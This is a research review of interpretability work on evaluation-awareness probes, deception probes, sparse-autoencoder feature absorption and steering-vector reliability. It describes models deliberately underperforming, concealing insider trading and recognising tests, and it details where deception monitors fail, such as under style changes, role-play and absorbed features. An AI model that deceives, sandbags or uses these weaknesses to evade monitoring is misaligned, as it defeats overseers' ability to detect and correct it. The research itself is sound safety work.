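Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models directly whether prompts looked like tests. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's four collections, the best reached only 0.622, and some models that had done well on the transcripts fell to chance (Gemma 2 9B went from 0.676 to 0.508). These models classified nearly all the benchmark-format prompts as tests, including user messages rewritten in that format. Format therefore distorts the models' own answers as well as the probes' results.

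Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the activations contain a more robust signal. They trained probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on reworded versions of other prompts from the same dataset. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the rewording cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. This is good evidence that the probes do not depend on exact wording. However, the rewording was meant to preserve each prompt's meaning, so a probe could still rely on a difference in subject matter between prompts that are tests and prompts that are not. Ruling that out would require varying subject matter independently of whether a prompt is a test, as Devbunova did with format.

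### Layers and model sizes

Chaudhary and colleagues had reported that evaluation awareness grows smoothly with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) checked this with 11 models from three families, using Nguyen and colleagues' method. Depth in the table runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the last layer. The last column gives the accuracy of each model's own answers about the same prompts, where guessing would score 50%.

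| Model | Depth of best probe | AUROC of best probe | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 50.8% |

Neither column of scores rises steadily with size, and in Gemma both fall. The probe results are also a poor guide to the models' answers. The smallest Llama model had the best probe of all but answered at chance, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

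Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones. The two Llama models, which are close in size, show no such shift. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the test context more abstractly and make it available sooner.

The Qwen 14B result suggests a simpler explanation. That model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 is the first layer. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, which combines information from different tokens, so at the first layer each token's activation depends on that token alone. The score is an average over tokens, so at this layer it amounts to a weighted word count. The direction, too, can reflect only the answer letters it was derived from. If a word count reaches 0.75, the tests and the other prompts in this part of the Situational Awareness Dataset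 must differ considerably in vocabulary or punctuation. Nguyen et al. and Nayan et al. used the same prompts, so their scores may partly reflect that difference too.

### Detecting, steering and predicting

In a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an experimenter fitted one direction to prompts that varied framing and format independently. The direction separated test framing from real-use framing with an AUROC of about 0.81 on wordings it had not been fitted to. When the experimenter prompted the model to underperform, steering along the direction changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, no more than steering along random directions did. The direction's scores also did not predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong (AUROC 0.54).

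Both negative results are tentative. The steering was gentle, and two methods for identifying the questions the model had deliberately failed agreed on only 54% of them, so no probe could have matched both. Stronger steering can have an effect. When Nayan and colleagues steered the same model at three layers at once, its compliance rate on harmful requests shifted by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Steering other models at a single layer had barely changed their ability to recognise tests.

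Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant (−0.79). Models that were better at recognising tests in chat transcripts changed their behaviour less when someone reframed a harmful request. Recognising tests in transcripts had almost no correlation with the strength of the probe signal (−0.11) or with performance on Devbunova's crossed prompts (−0.18). Ordinary benchmark scores, by contrast, mostly correlate positively with each other.

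Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three things. If so, we would expect weak correlations, but some of these could be weak because of noise instead. On the crossed prompts, even the best model scored 0.622 and many were near chance, so much of the difference between models may be random. The results still don't support treating one score as a measure of all six.

### Probes for deception

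The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it. Each factual statement in the training data appears with two different instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The researchers supply the statement, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and leave out the activations for its last five tokens. At "The blue whale is the...", the text does not yet reveal whether the statement will be true. A logistic regression learns to tell from the remaining activations which instruction preceded the statement.

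This design keeps the statement's wording constant, which removes many of the correlates that confounded the truth probes. The probe was trained on simple facts, yet it had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. However, it sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

The only remaining difference between the two halves of the training data is the instruction. But an instruction to be deceptive combines a request for false statements, a character to play, and an implication that someone is to be misled. These three always occur together in the training data.

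### One label, many kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other single factor accounted for more than 3%. They repeated the analysis on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and got 71.0%. They infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the statement is about. However, a factor's share depends on how widely the researchers varied it. The sets of facts were all short factual statements, while the instructions differed much more in what they asked for. The result shows that the instruction matters a great deal, but not that the probes detect intent specifically.

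They then wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and overt lying, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. These are five of the ten:

| Kind of deception | AUROC, standard instructions | AUROC, best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
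| Repeating a lie about a known fact when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The name "deception probe" therefore covers near-perfect detection, performance no better than guessing, and a score worse than guessing. The standard probe averaged 0.689 across the ten sets, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797.

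The last figure is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winning probe by its results on the same set. When they picked the best probe on half of a set and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In new test scenarios they wrote for each kind of deception, the probe meant for that kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. So specialisation helps, but a probe's name doesn't reliably indicate what it detects.

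Sixteen separately named probes need not detect 16 separate mechanisms. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores (0.84 to 0.97), and all 16 fell into four groups. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the specialised probes may share a general signal. The grouping is stronger evidence that the kinds of deception do not each have their own direction than that there are exactly four directions.

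One example suggests why the standard probe could score below 0.5. The model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe responds when an answer departs from what the role calls for, and that the overt-lie probe responds more to whether the answer is correct. Most of the training data for such probes does not separate these two properties.

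### Falsehoods that mislead nobody

People say false things all the time without deceiving anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used this to test two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, one trained on pairs of instructions and the other on role-play. They wrote prompts that keep the surface features of deception but involve no attempt to mislead:

- sarcasm, such as calling the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated", and games in which only wrong answers are allowed
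- characters with limited knowledge, such as a medieval farmer who explains that the human eye can see evil spirits
- reciting, translating or paraphrasing somebody else's deceptive line, as an actor or translator would

Every response counted as honest, so every flag was a false positive, and the probes often produced many. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes do not distinguish the presence of a falsehood from the intention to deceive.

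The translator is the most informative case because a probe that responds to deceptive content should flag the translation, while a probe for the speaker's intent should not. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the standard probe flagged harmless fiction. These results don't imply that the probes miss real deception, but they do mean that a high score alone is not evidence of an attempt to mislead.

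### Uncertainty, style and instructions

A deception probe might also be measuring something unrelated to honesty, such as output uncertainty. Earlier work had found that models spread their probability over more possible next words when they lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this explanation on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and three sets of deceptive responses. The correlation between probe score and uncertainty was at most 0.454 in magnitude, and its sign changed between cases. Removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. This rules out uncertainty as the main explanation, at least when models are instructed to deceive.

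The probes did much worse, however, when the style of the answers changed. Probes trained on plain factual answers were nearly perfect on similar answers (AUROC 0.998 or above). Kumar then had the models give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the largest.

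More varied training data helped. Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training set and tested the new probes on the other four:

| Model | Plain training data | With four styles added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar presents this as a recovery from 0.485 to 0.983 in the largest model, but that comparison combines two changes. The first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34, where the probe trained on plain data already averaged 0.921 on the new styles. Most of the recovery therefore came from the choice of layer, and adding variety to the training data contributed about 0.06. That is still a worthwhile gain on styles missing from the training data. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at 0.932.

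The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. In the largest model, a probe trained on false factual answers scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs, while one trained on role-play scored 0.774 on the false factual answers. Kumar rightly takes such failures as evidence against a single deception direction. Kumar also argues that the first principal component of the activations reached only 0.61 to 0.80, but this is much weaker evidence, because deception need not be what varies most. Any linear probe, even one that uses 50 components, combines them into a single direction, so one direction was enough for near-perfect detection within each set of responses.

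Between 29% and 41% of the factual answers labeled deceptive may have been correct, because the model gave the right answer despite an instruction to lie. If the probe detected false statements, it should have scored these answers like honest ones. Instead it separated them from honest answers just as well as it separated real lies (0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model), so its scores evidently depended on the instruction. Kumar notes that the probe could be detecting either an intention to deceive or simply a trace of the prompt, and considers the trace more likely. To tell the two apart, researchers would need examples of deception without an instruction to lie.

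### Where a bundled probe is useful

A probe doesn't have to isolate one mechanism to be useful. Kumar points out that if someone wants to know whether a model is operating under an instruction to deceive, a probe that tracks the instruction is suitable even when the model's answer happens to be true. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues note that a direction that fails to change behaviour when used for steering may still be good for detection. Both points support the summary claim, and they hold as long as the things the probe combines also occur together where people use it.

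Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that a probe flags 90% of those, 1% of plain honest answers, and half of all jokes, stories and role-play. A company that handles billing questions sees almost no jokes or stories. Out of 10,000 answers there, the probe flags 90 deceptive ones and 99 honest ones, so nearly half of its flags are correct. On a general chat service with the same rate of deception, a fifth of the honest answers are jokes, stories or role-play. Out of 10,000 answers there, the same probe flags 90 deceptive ones and about 1,070 honest ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct.

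Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception concerns them, then choose a probe for it and validate it on matching cases. Their results support this advice, provided the probe is actually validated on such cases. On nine of the ten sets, a probe trained on part of the set scored at least 0.993 on the rest, so the activations nearly always contain something that separates honest from deceptive responses within a given set. Some of what the probe detects may be specific to that set, so the billing company should test its probe on honest and deceptive answers to its own customers' questions, including occasional requests for jokes.

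## Splitting a learned direction into smaller features

If a deception probe's score combines a false statement, a role and an instruction, researchers would like to separate them. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as sums of simpler pieces. For an activation x,

x = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm + error

Each d is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and its f is the feature's strength in a particular text. A feature *fires* when its f is above zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and the error is whatever the sum does not reproduce. The set of features is called the *dictionary*. For an activation of 2,304 numbers, it might contain 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 fire at once.

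Nobody specifies the features in advance. Training looks for a dictionary that minimises

(length of error)² + penalty for using many features

Researchers then read the texts on which a feature fires and give it a name.

Suppose that a probe for polite emails has the direction w = 2·d1 + d2 − d3, where d1 fires on thanks, d2 on formal titles and d3 on swearing. If the three features have length 1 and are at right angles, an email's score is 2·f1 + f2 − f3, plus a constant and any part of the error that lies along w. Leaving out those last two terms, three very different emails get the same score:

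| Email | Thanks (f1) | Titles (f2) | Swearing (f3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Formal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grateful but foul-mouthed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The features distinguish emails that the probe cannot. Whether each feature is itself one thing is a further question.

### Tracing four probes to their features

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced four probes back to the features behind them in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features reconstruct the output of the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, and a feature from one layer can also help reconstruct this output in later layers. For each prompt, they worked backwards from the probe's score to the features that most influenced it, and did the same for the token the network was about to write.

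Their main results are for Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Each probe was a difference of averages:

- **Toxicity**, trained on offensive sentences and inoffensive rewrites. Two first-layer features carry most of the signal. One fires on insults about mental capacity, and the other on expletives and slurs.
- **Sentiment**, trained on film reviews. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on good and bad reviews. Another fires on superlatives, including those in proper names.
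- **Reasoning**, trained on questions that need several steps and questions that need one fact. One feature appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts. It fires on either-or comparisons such as "formal or casual".
- **Truthfulness**, trained on simple statements, many of them about cities. One leading feature fires on place names and another on factual claims in the style of news reports.

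Several of these features seem to reflect properties of the training data. The toxicity data kept the topic constant so that the probe could not use topical keywords, but a polite rewrite still removes the offensive words, which the probe could use instead. The reasoning feature detects a form of question, much as some probes for evaluation awareness detect multiple-choice format. Palit and colleagues call the place-name feature a falsehood detector because false statements contain mismatches such as Berlin with France. But a feature that fires on place names would also fire when Berlin is correctly paired with Germany, so it cannot detect the mismatch by itself.

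The list of features also explains some probes much better than others. The presence or absence of each feature predicted the ranking of toxicity scores well (a correlation of up to 0.86) and the ranking of truthfulness scores moderately (up to 0.66). It explained at most 23% of the variation in sentiment scores and 14% in reasoning scores. These predictions ignored how strongly each feature fired, which may matter more for sentiment than for slurs.

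### What removing the features does

Palit and colleagues traced each probe's score on a prompt to roughly 330 to 380 features, after discarding those with little influence. About half of these features also influenced the next token. The researchers removed three groups in turn: features traced only from the probe (130 to 203), features traced only from the next token (297 to 539), and features traced from both (166 to 195). The table gives the probe's average score after each removal and, in brackets, how often the network's preferred next token changed.

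| Probe | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The first two groups have nearly opposite effects. Removing about 190 features cut the toxicity score by 60% and never changed the next token, while removing about 350 others always changed the token but barely changed the score. The reasoning scores were all negative, so removal moved them up towards zero. The same pattern appeared in a smaller Llama model, except for truthfulness. That model's truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing and had only about 11 features of its own, and removing them had no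 effect.

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the one Palit and colleagues draw, which is that knowing and saying use separate circuits. They defined the first two groups by excluding features shared by the probe and the token, which makes a clean separation likely. The shared features are the ones that could link a concept to what the network writes, and removing them lowered the truthfulness score by 93% and changed the next token in two thirds of cases. The next token is also a narrow measure of output, since a network might write the same next token and then continue differently.

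Still, the probe-only features show that a probe's score can change a lot without any immediate effect on the output. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) report a related finding in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. During training, probes for several concepts continued to perform well even after the model's prediction error had become less sensitive to the directions the probes used.

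The features also varied between prompts. Palit and colleagues describe a stable core because the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. But for truthfulness, three of the leading features each appeared in only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts, so each contributed nothing to the score on most prompts.

The names given to these features are uncertain. Palit and colleagues describe one first-layer feature as firing on expletives and slurs in the toxicity probe, but as marking the language of film reviews in the sentiment probe. The feature might respond to something broader that includes both, or one of the descriptions might be wrong.

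### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

A feature can also fail to fire on examples that clearly fit its name. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one cause to the penalty for using many features.

Suppose that a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along perpendicular directions *g* and *s*, each of length 1. The activation for "short" is then *g* + *s*. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both to fire at strength 1, for a total of 2. A second dictionary could have a "short" feature that points along *g* + *s* instead. This feature would reproduce the activation at a strength of 1.41 (the length of *g* + *s*) without the "starts with S" feature needing to fire. Both dictionaries have zero error, so the penalty favours the second.

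This works because "short" always starts with S. If *s* sometimes occurred without *g*, the combined feature would add an unwanted *g* in those cases and increase the error. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the learned version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They call this *feature absorption* and proved that it lowers the training loss in this setting.

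They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its component along the S direction was about a fifth as large as the main S feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along that direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the network's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the feature's component along the S direction, setting it to zero no longer had much effect.

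Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active features did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, extends their measure to cover partial absorption and cases where several specific features share the role of the general one.

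The names of features can therefore mislead anyone who splits a probe into features. If researchers did this with a probe for "starts with S" on the word "short", the main contributor would be a feature called "short", whose name doesn't indicate that it carries information about the first letter. Similarly, a safety monitor that relied on a feature labelled "deception" could miss bluffs if bluffing had its own feature, because the general one might not fire on them. An ordinary linear probe avoids this problem, and in Chanin and colleagues' tests it identified first letters better than the best single feature from any of the dictionaries.

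### Dictionaries of different sizes

The number of parts also depends on the size of the dictionary. A single "mathematics" feature in a small dictionary may become "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues give a real example, where one feature fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". They do not consider this *feature splitting* a problem in itself, because both halves are easy to recognise and either version may be useful.

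Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many things a probe combines. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites Bussmann and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries learn some entirely new features and some finer versions of old ones. Leask and colleagues reported further splitting in larger dictionaries in 2025. If a larger dictionary split the "thanks" feature in the politeness example into thanks for gifts and thanks for help, the probe would have four parts instead of three, even though neither the probe nor the network had changed. Palit and colleagues' count of 330 to 380 features behind each probe likewise applies to only one transcoder.

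Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. In 2025 Chanin and colleagues described *feature hedging*, in which a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. The earlier example of customer reviews, where most of the praise was for restaurants, shows why. Suppose a dictionary has only one feature, which fires at strength 1 on all praise. If the constant b is free to adjust, the direction that minimises the squared error is the difference between the average activations with and without praise. This is the same mixture of tone and restaurant topic that the simplest probe gave.

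Although the autoencoder was trained without labels, part of the missing concept's contribution still went to a correlated feature, as the omitted-variable formula describes.

A larger dictionary could give the restaurant topic its own feature and remove the need for this compromise. But it would also have more room for specific features that absorb general ones. Neither a low error nor a recognisable name shows that a dictionary has the right number of features.

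### The error as another catch-all term

Even large dictionaries leave an error that contains everything the features miss. Researchers who experiment on features often add this error back so that the network behaves normally, as Chanin and colleagues did in their tests on first letters.

Engels and colleagues studied the error in three models from the Gemma and Llama families. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation:

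error = B·x + remainder

B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, so the error is not just random noise. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained. Large dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

An error can be predictable without containing missing features. If an autoencoder made every activation 10% too small, the error would be exactly 0.1x and B would predict it perfectly. Engels and colleagues checked for such shrinkage and found that it did not explain most of the result. They think large parts of the activation space contain linear features that the dictionaries have mostly not learned.

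By contrast, the part of the error that was not linearly predictable stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and half of that is linearly predictable. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the unpredictable part is still 15%, the predictable part has fallen from 15% to 5%. If this pattern continues, larger dictionaries alone will never remove the whole error.

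Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the remainder fitted worse and produced features that were harder to interpret. But leaving out either part made the network's next-token predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

So the common-cause claim does not hold for the error, because the error contains at least two parts that respond differently to a larger dictionary. The remainder may not be one thing either, because Engels and colleagues define it only as what a linear map could not predict. They reduced it slightly by choosing better feature strengths for the same dictionary, and more by using the outputs of autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the network. Some of it therefore comes from how the autoencoder computes the strengths, and some from information that earlier dictionaries captured.

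A small reconstruction error can still matter a lot for a probe. In Bürger and colleagues' study, the two main components related to truth accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the activations, so an autoencoder that reproduced 90% of the variance could in principle miss both. This problem remained in 2026, when Palit and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot trace any feature that the transcoder omits or merges with another.

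### Why steering sometimes reverses

The intervention claim needs a separate test, because steering along a direction that separates examples well may not change behaviour reliably. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, online 2026), Braun asked why steering works for some behaviours and not others.

Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, Braun ran 250 questions twice, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other. Braun averaged the differences between the paired activations to get the *steering vector*, then added it to the model's activations while the model answered 500 new questions.

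On average, steering made the matching answer more likely, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Braun counted even the smallest shift in the wrong direction, so a vector with no consistent effect would also be expected to give a share of 50%, and that figure doesn't show that steering strongly reversed the behaviour half the time.

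The first predictor of reliable steering was how well the individual differences agreed with their average. The table gives an invented example with three questions per behaviour and activations of only two numbers:

| | Consistent behaviour | Inconsistent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Difference for question 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Difference for question 2 | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Difference for question 3 | (3, 0) | (1, −3) |
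| Steering vector (average) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Average cosine similarity to steering vector | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The differences have the same average length in both columns (about 3.1), but in the second column they largely cancel. The resulting vector also points away from the difference for question 2. If the model represents the behaviour in question 2 with that difference, adding the vector will make the behaviour less likely there.

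Braun found such cancellation in the real data. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Relative to their average, the lengths of these differences did not vary much more for hard behaviours than for easy ones, so the main problem seems to be that the differences point in inconsistent directions.

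The second predictor was separation along the steering vector. Braun measured each activation's position along the vector and calculated

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread around each average

If both groups follow a normal distribution with equal spread, about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, compared with 31% when d′ is 1. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

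Braun also trained classifiers that separated the two groups completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. Braun tested them on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the hard-to-steer behaviours clearly along some other direction.

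### Several vectors for one behaviour

Braun then produced each behaviour's steering vector in seven ways, for example by adding instructions or worked examples to the training questions. This is close to the test the intervention claim requires, because it changes the same behaviour in several ways.

Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But their average effects were similar, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with the others. Their effects on individual questions were much less similar, and for some pairs of methods, one vector tended to work best on the questions where the other worked worst. The intervention claim therefore roughly holds for averages over a set of questions, but not for single answers.

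Braun interprets the seven vectors as different linear approximations to a nonlinear representation. They could also be different mixtures of several linear features, which would produce much the same disagreement between questions. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, and Braun acknowledges that the link between geometry and reliability is only a correlation. That correlation also comes from one model, released in 2023, answering two-choice questions.

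Sparse autoencoders offer one way to make steering more specific. Braun describes a method by Chalnev and colleagues that learns how steering vectors change the strength of every feature in a dictionary, then builds a vector that raises one chosen feature while changing the others as little as possible. This could reduce side effects when the feature matches the intended concept. But with absorption, a vector built to raise the "starts with S" feature would target a feature that never fires on "short", even though the model can spell the word.
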